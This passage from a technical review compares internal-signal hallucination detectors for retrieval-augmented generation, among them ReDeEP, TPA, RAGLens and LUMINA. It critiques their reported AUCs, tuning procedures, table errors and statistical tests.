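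| Test set | Model | Token version | Chunk version | Strongest competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Llama-2-7B | 0.733 | 0.746 | RAGAS, 0.729 |
| RAGTruth | Llama-2-13B | 0.818 | 0.824 | SEP, 0.809 |
| RAGTruth | Llama-3-8B | 0.752 | 0.729 | SAPLMA, 0.709 |
| Dolly (AC) | Llama-2-7B | 0.688 | 0.795 | Trulens, 0.711 |
| Dolly (AC) | Llama-2-13B | 0.723 | 0.842 | EigenScore, 0.721 |
| Dolly (AC) | Llama-3-8B | 0.670 | 0.735 | Trulens, 0.704 |

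RAGAS splits an answer into short claims and uses GPT-4o-mini to check each one against the document. Trulens uses GPT-4o-mini to rate how much the answer overlaps with the document. SAPLMA and SEP are classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors, and EigenScore measures how consistent a model's answers are in meaning.

The chunk version beats every competitor in all six comparisons, but most of its leads on RAGTruth are small. The RAGTruth test set has 450 answers per model, so an AUC near 0.74 has a margin of error of about 0.05. Comparing two detectors on the same answers is more precise, but the 0.017 lead for Llama-2-7B could still be chance. The leads on Dolly (AC) are larger for both Llama-2 models, at 0.08 and 0.12, although that set has only about 100 answers per model. The token version does worse there and loses to at least one competitor for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

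For Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth, the type of task predicts hallucinations almost as well as ReDeEP's score does. Flagging every business overview would give an AUC of about 0.71, compared with 0.73 for ReDeEP's token version. Competitors trained on internal vectors may benefit from the type of task in the same way, so this casts more doubt on ReDeEP's absolute accuracy than on its ranking.

ReDeEP has a clearer speed advantage over methods that call another language model. For Llama-2-7B, the chunk version takes 0.12 seconds per query and the token version 0.20, compared with 4.02 for RAGAS. However, SEP, SAPLMA and ITI (another classifier on internal activations) are at least as fast, at 0.10 to 0.12 seconds, and have AUCs of 0.70 to 0.72. Some timings probably leave out part of the work. For example, length-normalised entropy, an uncertainty measure, needs several sampled answers but takes only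 0.05 seconds, half as long as perplexity, which needs one.

The comparison is also dated. Sun and colleagues first posted the paper in October 2024 and revised it in January 2025, when GPT-4o-mini was already one of the weaker judges available. A newer judge would probably raise the scores of RAGAS and Trulens, but it would have less effect on ReDeEP's speed advantage.

### Errors in the published comparison

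Four of the competing methods have the same published results for Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B: perplexity, length-normalised entropy, an "energy" measure of uncertainty, and SelfCheckGPT, which checks an answer against other answers sampled for the same question. All 36 figures match to four decimal places across both datasets.

This can't be right, because the two models wrote different answers with different labels, and perplexity depends on each model's own probabilities. The repeated figures seem to belong to the 7B model. On Dolly (AC), perplexity's recall is 0.7719, or 44 out of 57. Other methods' recall figures imply 57 or 58 hallucinated answers for the 7B model but 54 or 55 for the 13B model, and no whole number out of 54 or 55 gives 0.7719.

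The correct 13B results are therefore missing, and they might be much higher. Focus, an uncertainty method whose two results do differ, has an AUC of 0.623 for the 7B model and 0.789 for the 13B. A missing result would have to exceed 0.824 to beat ReDeEP on RAGTruth, which seems unlikely but possible.

A second problem with the recall column is that some of its values appear to be precision. For perplexity on RAGTruth with Llama-2-7B, Sun and colleagues report a recall of 0.519, an F1 of 0.675 and an accuracy of 0.533. These figures are inconsistent if 0.519 is recall, but they match exactly if it is precision. The method would then have flagged 420 of the 450 answers, including 218 of the 226 hallucinated ones, for a recall of 0.965. The same correction works for SAPLMA and ITI. All three methods therefore find more hallucinations than ReDeEP, which has a recall of 0.81, but only because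 they flag nearly every answer at the chosen threshold. Readers who compare the published recall values would wrongly conclude that ReDeEP finds many more. The AUC figures are unaffected because they don't depend on a threshold.

### What each score contributes

Sun and colleagues also tested each score separately. These are the AUCs on RAGTruth:

| Model | Version | PKS alone | ECS alone | Both |
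|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Token | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.733 |
| Llama-2-13B | Token | 0.721 | 0.804 | 0.818 |
| Llama-3-8B | Token | 0.610 | 0.734 | 0.752 |
| Llama-2-7B | Chunk | 0.618 | 0.710 | 0.746 |
| Llama-2-13B | Chunk | 0.661 | 0.723 | 0.824 |
| Llama-3-8B | Chunk | 0.608 | 0.692 | 0.729 |

In the token version, adding PKS to ECS raises the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02. PKS is itself a useful predictor for the Llama-2 models, so the small gain suggests that the two scores mostly carry the same information. As a rough guide, if the scores were independent within each group of answers, faithful and hallucinated, and normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, the best combination for Llama-2-7B would have an AUC of about 0.78, well above the reported 0.733.

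The chunk version gains more from combining the scores. For Llama-2-13B, the AUC rises from 0.723 with ECS alone to 0.824 with both scores, while the same calculation for independent scores gives about 0.77. The scores must partly correct each other's errors, as expected if the confounding argument is right. This is the paper's best evidence for that argument, but it comes mainly from one model. For the other two, the combined AUC on RAGTruth is only about 0.01 above the figure for independent scores.

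The comparison probably understates how well PKS works alone in the chunk version. Both versions average PKS over the answer, so it should work about equally well in each. But for Llama-2-13B, its AUC is 0.721 in the token version and 0.661 in the chunk version, probably because the token version uses 17 layers and the chunk version uses only three. Sun and colleagues seem to have chosen these layers for the combined detector. It would be fairer to choose them again for PKS alone.

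The more useful score on Dolly (AC) depends on the model. With Llama-3-8B, PKS alone gives the chunk version an AUC of 0.733, and adding ECS raises it only to 0.735. With Llama-2-7B, ECS alone reaches 0.755 and PKS alone 0.638. This inconsistency is awkward for a method that is supposed to reflect a general mechanism of hallucination.

### How much tuning the detector needs

Sun and colleagues chose the heads, layers and weights separately for each model, dataset and version:

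| Model | RAGTruth, token | RAGTruth, chunk | Dolly (AC), token | Dolly (AC), chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 head, 10 layers, β = 0.2 | 3 heads, 4 layers, β = 0.6 | 4 heads, 3 layers, β = 0.2 | 7 heads, 3 layers, β = 1.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 2 heads, 17 layers, β = 0.6 | 9 heads, 3 layers, β = 1.8 | 4 heads, 5 layers, β = 0.6 | 11 heads, 3 layers, β = 0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 heads, 30 layers, β = 0.4 | 2 heads, 5 layers, β = 1.2 | 1 head, 1 layer, β = 0.1 | 1 head, 1 layer, β = 0.1 |

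The researchers first ranked the heads and layers by how strongly their scores correlated with the hallucination labels on a validation set (labelled answers kept apart from the test). They then searched for the best number of heads and of layers, each between 1 and 32, and the best β between 0 and 2 in steps of 0.1, with α fixed at 1. They used a greedy search, which tries only some of the 32 × 32 × 19 = 19,456 possible combinations.

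The paper calls the selected heads copying heads, but this procedure selects them for their link with the labels, whether or not they copy. ReDeEP therefore needs labelled answers from the model it will monitor, as SAPLMA and other trained classifiers do.

On RAGTruth, the token version uses 30 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, while the chunk version uses five. These counts are hard to reconcile with the idea of a few "knowledge" layers late in the network. If memory overrode the document mainly in a few particular layers, both versions should use roughly the same ones.

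A test in the paper partly explains this. When Sun and colleagues varied one setting at a time, the number of layers hardly changed the AUC, so the search could pick 5 or 30 almost by chance. The other settings mattered more. In the chunk version for Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth, the AUC ranged from about 0.74 to 0.82 depending on the number of heads, and varying β gave a similar range. That difference of 0.08 is about five times the method's lead over the strongest competitor for that model, although Sun and colleagues describe the method as stable.

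It is also unclear how well Sun and colleagues separated the answers they used to choose settings from those they used for testing. RAGTruth comes with a training set and a test set, but they don't say where their validation answers came from. For Dolly (AC), they used two-fold validation, which means choosing settings on half the answers, testing them on the other half and then swapping the halves. Each half has only about 50 answers, of which about 20 are hallucinated for Llama-3-8B. With so few examples, the best heads and weights could easily differ between the halves, but they report only one combination.

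They don't report how well settings chosen on one dataset work on the other. That result would matter most to someone running a RAG system, who rarely has hundreds of labelled answers to the kind of question users will ask next. The settings in the table give little reason to expect good transfer. For Llama-2-13B in the chunk version, β, the weight on ECS, is 1.8 on RAGTruth and 0.2 on Dolly (AC).

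### Replacing the scores with semantic entropy

PKS responds to any change in the predicted token, even one that doesn't affect the meaning. A layer that changes the prediction from "big" to "large" may get the same PKS as one that changes it from "Taiwan" to "Germany". To fix this, *SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) bases the detector on semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's possible answers differ in meaning.

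To calculate semantic entropy, a program samples several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same thing. Suppose seven of ten answers name Germany and three name Taiwan. The entropy is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten named Germany and 0.69 if they were evenly split.

Sampling ten answers for every question is slow, so Wang uses linear probes to predict the semantic entropy. A linear probe is a simple model that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an internal vector. Sampling is needed only to train the probe, which can then estimate the entropy from a single pass through the language model. SEP, a competing method in Sun and colleagues' comparison, works the same way. SEReDeEP keeps ReDeEP's pairing of a document score with a memory score but calculates both with probes.

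A detector that relies on semantic entropy could miss the cases where the model's memory overrides the document most completely. Semantic entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the meaning of its answer, and a model can be certain while ignoring the document. If the model answers "Germany" in all ten samples when the answer in the passage is "Taiwan", the semantic entropy is zero.

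## Detectors trained on signals from the whole model

ReDeEP uses two hand-designed scores from a few heads and layers. Several newer detectors measure hundreds or thousands of signals inside a model and fit a classifier to labelled answers to learn which ones predict hallucinations. Most of them report higher AUCs than ReDeEP on RAGTruth. However, the classifier may use anything that predicts the label, including clues about the task or which model wrote the answer.

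### Splitting a token's probability into seven sources

In *TPA*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that an answer depends on more than the document and the feed-forward layers. Their method splits the probability of each generated token into contributions from seven sources: the question, the document, the earlier tokens of the answer, the current token (the last one before the prediction), the feed-forward layers, the final normalisation, and the current token's starting vector.

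It takes repeated readings of the residual stream, as the logit lens does, but leaves out the normalisation:

$$\Phi(x,y)=\big[\text{Softmax}(x\,W_U)\big]_y$$

Here *y* is the token that the model went on to write, and Φ is the probability that *y* would have if the model stopped at vector *x*. The contribution of a part is the change in Φ from just before it to just after it. For layer *l*, this gives

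$$\Delta P_{\text{att}}^{l}=\Phi(x^{\text{mid},l},y)-\Phi(x^{l-1},y),\qquad \Delta P_{\text{ffn}}^{l}=\Phi(x^{l},y)-\Phi(x^{\text{mid},l},y)$$

where *x* with the superscript "mid" is the vector between the attention heads and the feed-forward layer. The starting vector contributes its own reading. The final normalisation contributes the difference between the model's actual probability and the last reading. When all the terms are added, the intermediate readings cancel out and leave the token's probability:

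$$P(y)=\Phi(x^{0},y)+\sum_{l}\Delta P_{\text{att}}^{l}+\sum_{l}\Delta P_{\text{ffn}}^{l}+\Delta P_{\text{norm}}$$

Suppose a one-layer model writes "Taiwan" with probability 0.60. The reading is 0.01 at the start, 0.31 after the attention heads and 0.21 after the feed-forward layer. The starting vector therefore contributes 0.01, attention 0.30, the feed-forward layer −0.10 and the normalisation 0.39, which add up to 0.60.

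The sum is exact however inaccurate the readings are, because the middle ones always cancel. The normalisation term is also hard to interpret. Normalising changes the scale of the vector, and the earlier readings don't account for this, so the last term includes whatever error results.

The method next divides each layer's attention contribution among its heads. It calculates how much each head adds to the score of *y* before the softmax, written *z*, and turns these amounts into shares:

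$$\Delta P_h^{l}=\Delta P_{\text{att}}^{l}\cdot\frac{e^{z_h}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If two heads add 2 and 0 to the score of "Taiwan", the first gets 88% of the 0.30, or 0.264, and the second gets 12%, or 0.036. The method then splits each head's amount according to where the head attends. If the first head puts 70% of its attention on the document, the document gets 0.185 of that head's 0.264.

This formula can credit the wrong source. The shares are always positive, so every head in a layer gets a contribution with the same sign. Suppose one head adds 2 to the score of "Taiwan" and another subtracts 3, and attention as a whole lowers the word's probability. The formula then assigns 99% of the decrease to the first head, although that head raised the score. If that head attends to the document, the formula wrongly counts the document as lowering the probability of "Taiwan". Lu and colleagues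 chose this formula because simple proportional shares become unstable when the heads' effects cancel out.

When the effects are small, the formula gives all heads similar shares. If all the *z* values lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the largest share is at most 1.22 times the smallest. The document's contribution then mostly reflects average attention and depends little on the heads' effects.

### From seven sources to a detector

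A large contribution from the feed-forward layers is normal for a word like "the" but might be suspicious for a name. Lu and colleagues therefore label every word in the answer with one of 18 parts of speech and average each of the seven contributions separately for each part of speech. This gives 126 features per answer. If an answer contains no numbers, the seven features for numbers are zero. The classifier is XGBoost, which adds up the results of many small decision trees.

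The table compares its AUC on RAGTruth with those of the chunk version of ReDeEP and NoVo, which uses the size of attention heads' outputs. NoVo was the strongest competitor for all five models.

| Model | TPA | NoVo | ReDeEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.787 | 0.761 | 0.746 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.868 | 0.851 | 0.824 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.821 | 0.826 | 0.729 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.910 | 0.842 | not tested |
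| Qwen3-8B | 0.824 | 0.792 | not tested |

RAGTruth has no answers from Qwen3-8B, so for that row Lu and colleagues generated some and had Claude Opus 4.6 label them. Claude matched the human labels on 82% of Llama-2-7B's answers. For the Llama-3-8B row, Lu and colleagues chose the classifier's settings using all the available answers before splitting them for cross-validation, so the test answers influenced the settings.

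The results also pool the three RAGTruth tasks, so some of the accuracy may come from recognising which task a response belongs to. TPA's features probably make this possible, since an overview full of opening hours has different number features from a news summary.

The model's confidence could also explain some of the accuracy. The seven contributions add up to the token's probability, so the features include how confident the model was in its nouns, numbers and so on. Lu and colleagues count this as an advantage, but they don't report how well a classifier would do with only those 18 average probabilities, which would show how much the seven-way split adds.

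Separating the parts of speech helps. Using the 126 features instead of seven averages over the whole answer raises F1 from 0.706 to 0.724 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.751 to 0.798 for Llama-2-13B.

A large contribution from the final normalisation to numbers makes the classifier more likely to predict a hallucination in Llama-2-7B but less likely in Llama-2-13B. Lu and colleagues suggest that larger models may use normalisation differently. The unnormalised readings may also be off by different amounts in the two models. Either way, the classifier has to be fitted again for each model.

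TPA is also slow. Extracting its features takes about 20 seconds per answer on an A100 graphics card, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per query in ReDeEP's published timings. Lu and colleagues processed one token at a time to save memory, but say the calculation could run in a single pass.

### An error in the Dolly (AC) comparison

TPA's apparent easy win over ReDeEP on Dolly (AC) is unreliable, because Lu and colleagues evidently copied the wrong column from Sun and colleagues' table and reported Pearson correlations as AUCs. Their AUC column includes a value of −0.0089, but an AUC can't be negative. Of the 24 AUC entries in the main table for eight earlier methods on three models, 23 match Sun and colleagues' Pearson correlations to four decimal places. The other is 0.5842 instead of 0.5902.

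With ReDeEP's actual AUCs, TPA is ahead for only one model:

| Model | TPA | ReDeEP, as printed in *TPA* | ReDeEP, actual AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.713 | 0.514 | 0.795 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.816 | 0.584 | 0.842 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.761 | 0.365 | 0.735 |

With only 100 answers per model, these differences could be due to chance. The RAGTruth comparison doesn't have this problem, but its full results include the duplicated Llama-2-13B figures from Sun and colleagues' paper.

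### Features from a sparse autoencoder

*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector called RAGLens. It uses features that a second network learns from the model's internal vectors, whereas TPA starts from parts of the network that the model's designers built in.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

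$$x\approx b+\sum_{k=1}^{K}z_k\,d_k,\qquad \text{with most } z_k=0$$

Each *d* is a direction the autoencoder has learned, *z* is how strongly that direction is present, and *b* is a constant vector. Training makes the sum as close as possible to the original vector while allowing only a few nonzero values of *z*. For Llama-2-7B, the dictionary of directions has 131,072 entries for vectors of 4,096 numbers, and only 192 entries are active at a time. Researchers call these entries features and hope that each one matches something recognisable, such as a date or a legal term. Training the autoencoder needs no hallucination labels, and Xiong and colleagues used public autoencoders where they could.

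RAGLens runs the model on the question, document and answer, then applies the autoencoder to the vectors from one layer. For Llama-2-7B, this layer is around the middle of the network. For each feature, RAGLens keeps the highest value across the answer's tokens, which suits short errors better than ReDeEP's averaging.

The program then ranks the features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing a feature's value reduces uncertainty about the label. Suppose there are 100 hallucinated answers and 100 faithful ones, and a feature is active in 40 of the hallucinated answers and 10 of the faithful ones. The uncertainty about the label is 1 bit before we know whether the feature is active and 0.909 bits on average afterward, so the mutual information is 0.091 bits. A feature that was active equally often in both groups would score 0.

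RAGLens keeps the 1,000 best features and fits a generalised additive model:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{1000}f_j(\bar z_j)$$

Here *p* is the estimated probability of a hallucination, each *z* with a bar is a feature's highest value, and each *f* is a curve fitted to the labelled answers. Because the model only adds up separate curves, a user can see exactly how much each feature raised or lowered the result.

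On RAGTruth, RAGLens has an AUC of 0.841 for Llama-2-7B and 0.896 for Llama-2-13B. On Dolly (AC), its AUCs are 0.876 and 0.857, respectively. All four are higher than the AUCs of ReDeEP and TPA.

The Dolly results are surprisingly good given how little data there was. Xiong and colleagues selected features on half of the answers and tested on the other half, so they had about 50 answers for choosing 1,000 features out of more than 100,000. To estimate mutual information, they divided each feature's values into 50 ranges of roughly equal size. That puts about one answer in each range, so a feature with 50 different random values would appear to predict every label perfectly. Someone needs to repeat this test on a larger set.

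Taking the highest value also favours features that track length. A feature that is active at random on one token in 1,000 will be active at least once in 26% of 300-token answers and 45% of 600-token answers. Longer answers in RAGTruth are more often hallucinated, so this feature would carry some information about the label even though it is meaningless.

The autoencoder may not add much accuracy. Xiong and colleagues also ran the method on the raw numbers in Llama-2-7B's vectors, without an autoencoder. The results were similar to those of RAGLens when the classifier could use many of the numbers, but fell faster when it could use only a few. The autoencoder therefore helps mainly by concentrating the relevant information in fewer signals, which makes the detector easier to inspect.

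### What the explanations look like

To describe a feature, Xiong and colleagues gave 24 example answers to GPT-5, along with the feature's value on each token. GPT-5 described feature 22790 in Llama-3.1-8B as "unsupported numeric/time specifics". This feature has high values in the phrase "at the age of 34" when the source gives no age, and higher values raise the predicted risk. Feature 17721, which lowers the risk, is active on words that the answer shares with the document, such as "arrested" in a sentence about someone who could be arrested on the spot.

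They tested the description of feature 22790 by having GPT-5 use it to predict the feature's strength in 24 new cases. The predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the actual values, so the description is informative but far from complete.

Other features are much narrower. One in Llama-2-13B is most active on the phrase "outdoor seating", and another responds to opening hours and ratings. Both topics are typical of RAGTruth's business overviews. These features may partly identify topics that models often get wrong in this dataset, whether or not a particular claim is wrong.

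Editing the document can help tell these possibilities apart. In one example, an answer gives 245 to 250 degrees Fahrenheit as the "soft ball" stage of cooking candy, but the passage gives that range for the "firm ball" stage. Feature 37877 in Llama-3.1-8B is highly active on the numbers. When Xiong and colleagues changed the passage to agree with the answer, the activity fell, so the feature responds to more than the presence of numbers.

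The feature's activation also fell when Xiong and colleagues removed the passage. This is odd, because GPT-5 described the feature as detecting numbers that the retrieved passages don't support, and without a passage no number is supported. The feature may instead respond to a mismatch with nearby text. Xiong and colleagues made such edits to only three examples, all chosen because the feature was highly active, so it is unclear how often the feature behaves this way.

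### Judging answers written by another model

Each autoencoder fits only the model it was trained on, but RAGLens can judge another model's answers by using a proxy model. With Llama-2-7B as the proxy, it had an AUC of 0.881 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.484 when the researchers asked the same model to reason step by step about whether an answer was faithful.

Tan and colleagues tried this with ECS and PKS. They calculated both scores for every head and layer of Qwen3-0.6B, which gave 476 signals, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 341. They trained a classifier on 7,799 sentences from Qwen's answers about financial reports and applied it to answers by GPT-4.1-mini. The classifier flags an answer if any sentence in it looks hallucinated.

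The published percentages imply that the detector caught 78 of 83 hallucinated answers and raised 46 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.75. GPT-5 caught 55 and raised five false alarms, for an F1 of 0.77. Asking Qwen3-0.6B directly gave an F1 of 0.45, so the trained classifier detected hallucinations much better than prompting the same small model did.

The comparison with GPT-5 is somewhat unfair because the labels came from an automatic detector, LettuceDetect, so GPT-5 was marked wrong whenever it correctly disagreed with a label. The method is also fairly slow, taking 42 seconds per answer to calculate the scores even with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters.

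*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) tests seven proxies with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. It uses 18 kinds of signals, including each head's attention to the document, how widely each head spreads its attention, the size of each feed-forward layer's output, and readings from the logit lens. One of the 18 is the score from HHEM, a separate hallucination detector made by Vectara. The paper doesn't report results without that score.

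Each proxy's best AUC on RAGTruth was between 0.814 and 0.837. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model beat an 8-billion-parameter one by at most 0.005, a gap too small to matter, though Singh and colleagues stress this result.

The two attention signals made up over 88% of the total input importance in a random forest, one of the classifiers. This is not strong evidence that attention matters most, because attention would get roughly that share if every input were equally useful. The attention signals have a separate value for every head, so they make up most of the inputs. They account for 2,048 of 2,135 inputs (96%) for Llama-3-8B and 85% for Gemma-2-2B, the lowest share among the seven models.

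The test was probably too easy. Singh and colleagues took 15,090 RAGTruth answers, the same number as in the official training set, and split them into their own training, validation and test sets. Because six models answered each RAGTruth prompt, a random split, which the paper suggests they used, would leave over 99% of test answers sharing a source document with at least one training answer. The classifier could then learn which documents tend to cause errors.

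### Why scores over several models look better

Singh and colleagues compare their AUCs, measured on answers by all six models, with ReDeEP's 0.733, which was measured only on answers by Llama-2-7B. Combining answers from several models can raise the AUC because the models hallucinate at different rates. GPT-4 hallucinates in about 9% of its RAGTruth answers and some weaker models in more than 50%. Given equal numbers of answers from a model with a 9% rate and one with a 50% rate, a detector that only recognised which model wrote each answer would get an AUC of 0.75.

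Singh and colleagues report similar AUCs for "GPT-4" and "Llama-2-7B", but these are no evidence that their detector works equally well on both. Their data didn't record which model wrote which answer, so the table uses artificial groups of 377 answers, as they explain in their limitations. Separate results for each model's own answers would show whether it does.

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) warn against comparing the two types of score and test several detectors on the same 2,700 answers from the official test set. Their method is simpler than TPA or RAGLens. A proxy processes the document, question and answer in one pass. The method then averages the vectors from one middle layer over the answer's tokens, reduces this average to 512 numbers and applies logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of those numbers into a probability.

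The AUC was 0.879 with a 3-billion-parameter proxy and 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Asking the same proxies whether the answer contained anything unsupported gave AUCs of 0.42 to 0.73. Rathmayr and colleagues also tested LettuceDetect, a model trained to mark unsupported words directly from the text. Its AUC was 0.864, which rose to 0.924 when they averaged its score with the largest proxy's. The internal signals therefore improve detection, but a good classifier that uses only the text performs nearly as well as they do.

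To focus a proxy model on the document, *CORTEX* runs the model on the same answer with and without the document and subtracts one final-layer vector from the other at each token. The difference shows how much the document changed the proxy's representation of that token.

A correct word late in an answer may show little direct change because it follows from an earlier sentence that already used the document. The method therefore also takes an attention-weighted average of the changes in the preceding answer tokens and subtracts it from the current token's change. A small neural network classifies each token from both vectors. In token-level tests on RAGTruth's question-answering data and HalluRAG, the method did better than an adapted version of RAGLens.

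### Labels and new data

All these detectors need labelled answers. TPA needs them from the model it will monitor. A proxy can learn from other models' answers, but it still needs many of them. Rathmayr and colleagues used 15,090 answers with human labels, and Singh and colleagues' general version used 72,135 examples from five datasets. *CORTEX* needs labels for individual tokens, which are even scarcer.

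A change in the model that writes the answers seems to do little harm. When Rathmayr and colleagues left one of the six models out of training, the AUC on that model's answers fell by only about 0.02, even when none of the test prompts had appeared in training. New kinds of text are harder. Xiong and colleagues trained RAGLens on one dataset and tested it on others, with Llama-2-7B as the proxy:

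| Trained on | RAGTruth | AggreFact | TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.881 | 0.802 | 0.764 |
| AggreFact (summaries by older models) | 0.533 | 0.833 | 0.612 |
| TofuEval (summaries of meetings) | 0.775 | 0.616 | 0.785 |

Detectors trained on RAGTruth transfer well, which Xiong and colleagues attribute to the dataset's mix of tasks. Detectors trained on AggreFact have almost no ability to judge RAGTruth answers. Transfer between tasks within RAGTruth is also uneven. A detector trained on news summaries has an AUC of 0.825 on question answering but 0.644 on business overviews, and one trained on business overviews has an AUC of only 0.539 on summaries. This unevenness fits with the narrow features for opening hours and outdoor seating.

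Singh and colleagues' detectors also did worse on new data. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten test sets held out of training, their accuracy was 67% to 70%, averaged over faithful and hallucinated answers. MiniCheck, a fact-checking model that uses only the text, scored 75%. Depending on the proxy, six to nine signals reversed direction, so values linked to hallucination in training were now linked to faithful answers. Singh and colleagues blame document length, since they cut training documents to 1,200 characters and the new ones averaged about 3,000. The cuts may also have removed the evidence for some correct answers, which would have taught the classifier to accept claims it couldn't check.

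Even if a detector still ranks answers well, its threshold may need adjusting. At the usual threshold of 0.5, Rathmayr and colleagues' best single proxy has an F1 of 0.76 across all six models. For the two models that hallucinate in only about 10% of their answers, F1 drops to 0.40. Some drop is unavoidable when errors are rare, and flagging every answer would give an F1 of only 0.18. But newer models' hallucination rates are likely to be closer to 10% than to the 50% of the weakest models in RAGTruth, so false alarms could easily outnumber the real errors a detector finds.

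## Whether the scores measure reliance on document and memory

A score can predict hallucinations without measuring what its name suggests. Answer length, for example, predicts hallucinations in RAGTruth to some extent but doesn't measure memory use. Sun and colleagues found a lower ECS and a higher PKS in hallucinated answers, which helps detection whatever the scores measure. But they also want to prevent hallucinations by strengthening some heads and weakening some feed-forward layers. That only makes sense if a low ECS means the model used the document too little and a high PKS means it relied too much on memory.

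Yeh and colleagues objected that nobody had shown that these scores measure reliance on the document and on memory. Their detector, LUMINA, first posted in September 2025, uses different scores for document and memory use, and they tested whether those scores behave as such measures should.

### Measuring document use by swapping the document

LUMINA runs the model twice over the same question and answer, once with the retrieved document and once with a random one. At each position in the answer, it compares the two predictions for the next token. If the model depends on the retrieved document, replacing it with a random one should change the prediction.

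The comparison uses a distance called maximum mean discrepancy:

$$E_t=\sum_{u,v}p_u p_v\,k(u,v)+\sum_{u,v}q_u q_v\,k(u,v)-2\sum_{u,v}p_u q_v\,k(u,v)$$

Here *p* gives the token probabilities with the retrieved document and *q* those with the random one. The function *k* is ½(1 + cosine), where the cosine compares the vectors that stand for tokens *u* and *v*. With this *k*, the formula simplifies to half the squared distance between two average vectors:

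$$E_t=\tfrac12\Big\lVert \sum_v p_v\hat e_v-\sum_v q_v\hat e_v\Big\rVert^2$$

where *e* with a hat is a token's vector scaled to length 1. Suppose "Taiwan" has probability 0.9 with the right document and 0.1 with a random one, "Germany" has the reverse, and the cosine between their vectors is 0.2. The score is then 0.51. The same change between "big" and "large", with a cosine of 0.8, would score only 0.13.

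The swap changes the model's input and measures the effect, whereas ECS relies on attention, which can be a poor guide to what affects an answer. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, removed one sentence at a time from the prompts for 3,270 yes-or-no questions and measured how much the answer's log-odds changed. One open model's average attention to a sentence typically explained about 0.5% of the variation in how much removing that sentence affected another open model. The first model's own removal effects explained a median of 40%. Attention might better predict removal effects within a single model.

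LUMINA's document score still has a weakness. The model is given the answer's earlier words in both runs, so if it has already written "Tai", it will predict "wan" with either document. "wan" then gets a score near zero even though it came from the document. *CORTEX* tries to correct for this.

The score also doesn't depend on which token the model wrote. In the ultrasound example, the passage probably had a large effect on the prediction just before the model wrote "20 and 32 weeks", because both numbers come from the passage. The wrong sentence would then get a high document score, which LUMINA treats as a sign of faithfulness.

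### Measuring memory use by when the prediction settles

For memory use, LUMINA measures how late in the network the model settles on its next token. The idea is that a late change means the layers are still adding stored knowledge:

$$R_t=\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l\left(1-\min\left\{\frac{f_l(y)}{p(y)},\,1\right\}\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l/H_l}$$

In this formula, *y* is the most likely next token and *p*(*y*) is its final probability. The logit lens gives a probability distribution over next tokens after layer *l*, where *f* is the probability of *y* and *H* is the distribution's entropy, which measures uncertainty.

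Suppose a four-layer model gives "Taiwan" a final probability of 0.8, and the readings after the first three layers are 0, 0.2 and 0.8. The gaps are 1, 0.75 and 0, so the numerator is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.75 + 3 × 0 = 2.5. If each reading has an entropy of 2, the denominator is (1 + 2 + 3)/2 = 3 and the score is 0.83. If the readings are instead 0, 0 and 0.2, the prediction settles later and the score rises to 1.75.

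The denominator makes the score depend on uncertainty as well as lateness. If the entropy in this example were 1 instead of 2, both scores would halve. For two of the four models that Yeh and colleagues tested, the detector performed almost as well with the entropy part alone. Its AUC was 0.768 for Llama-3-8B and 0.843 for Llama-2-13B, compared with 0.770 and 0.855 with both parts. For Mistral-7B, adding the lateness part raised the AUC much more, from 0.672 to 0.768.

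LUMINA then multiplies the memory score by the probability of the token the model wrote, divided by the probability of the most likely token. If the model picks a token with probability 0.1 when the most likely token had 0.5, a score of 1.75 falls to 0.35. This adjustment makes sense for a measure of memory use, but it lowers the hallucination score for errors caused by randomly sampling an unlikely token.

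An answer's final score is half its average memory score minus half its average document score. LUMINA doesn't select heads or layers, so it avoids most of ReDeEP's tuning.

### Four tests of the scores

Yeh and colleagues derived four predictions that should hold if their scores measure document and memory use, and tested them on RAGTruth. The document score should be higher for answers written with documents than for answers written without them, and higher in news summaries than in question answering. The memory score should rise when the program removes the document but keeps the same answer, and should be higher in business overviews than in news summaries.

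All four predictions held for every model. The table gives the t-statistics, which measure a difference in units of its standard error:

| Model | Document score: with documents vs without | Document score: summaries vs questions | Memory score: without documents vs with | Memory score: overviews vs summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 79.9 | 27.7 | 101.2 | 15.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 73.5 | 20.5 | 91.0 | 7.7 |
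| Llama-3-8B | 94.2 | 6.4 | 102.4 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 88.7 | 6.2 | 109.3 | 9.7 |

These numbers look strong partly because each test uses more than 65,000 tokens, enough to make even tiny differences statistically significant. For Mistral-7B, a t-statistic of 6.2 corresponds to a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations if the two groups are similar in size. If the scores are also roughly normal, a random token from a summary would score higher than a random token from an answer to a question only about 51% of the time.

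The tests also treat tokens as independent, but tokens from the same answer share a document, a topic and a style. Suppose each answer has 150 tokens and the correlation between scores within an answer is 0.1. The true standard error would then be about four times as large, and the test statistic of 6.2 would fall to 1.6, just short of the usual threshold for a one-sided test. The comparisons with and without documents would still pass easily.

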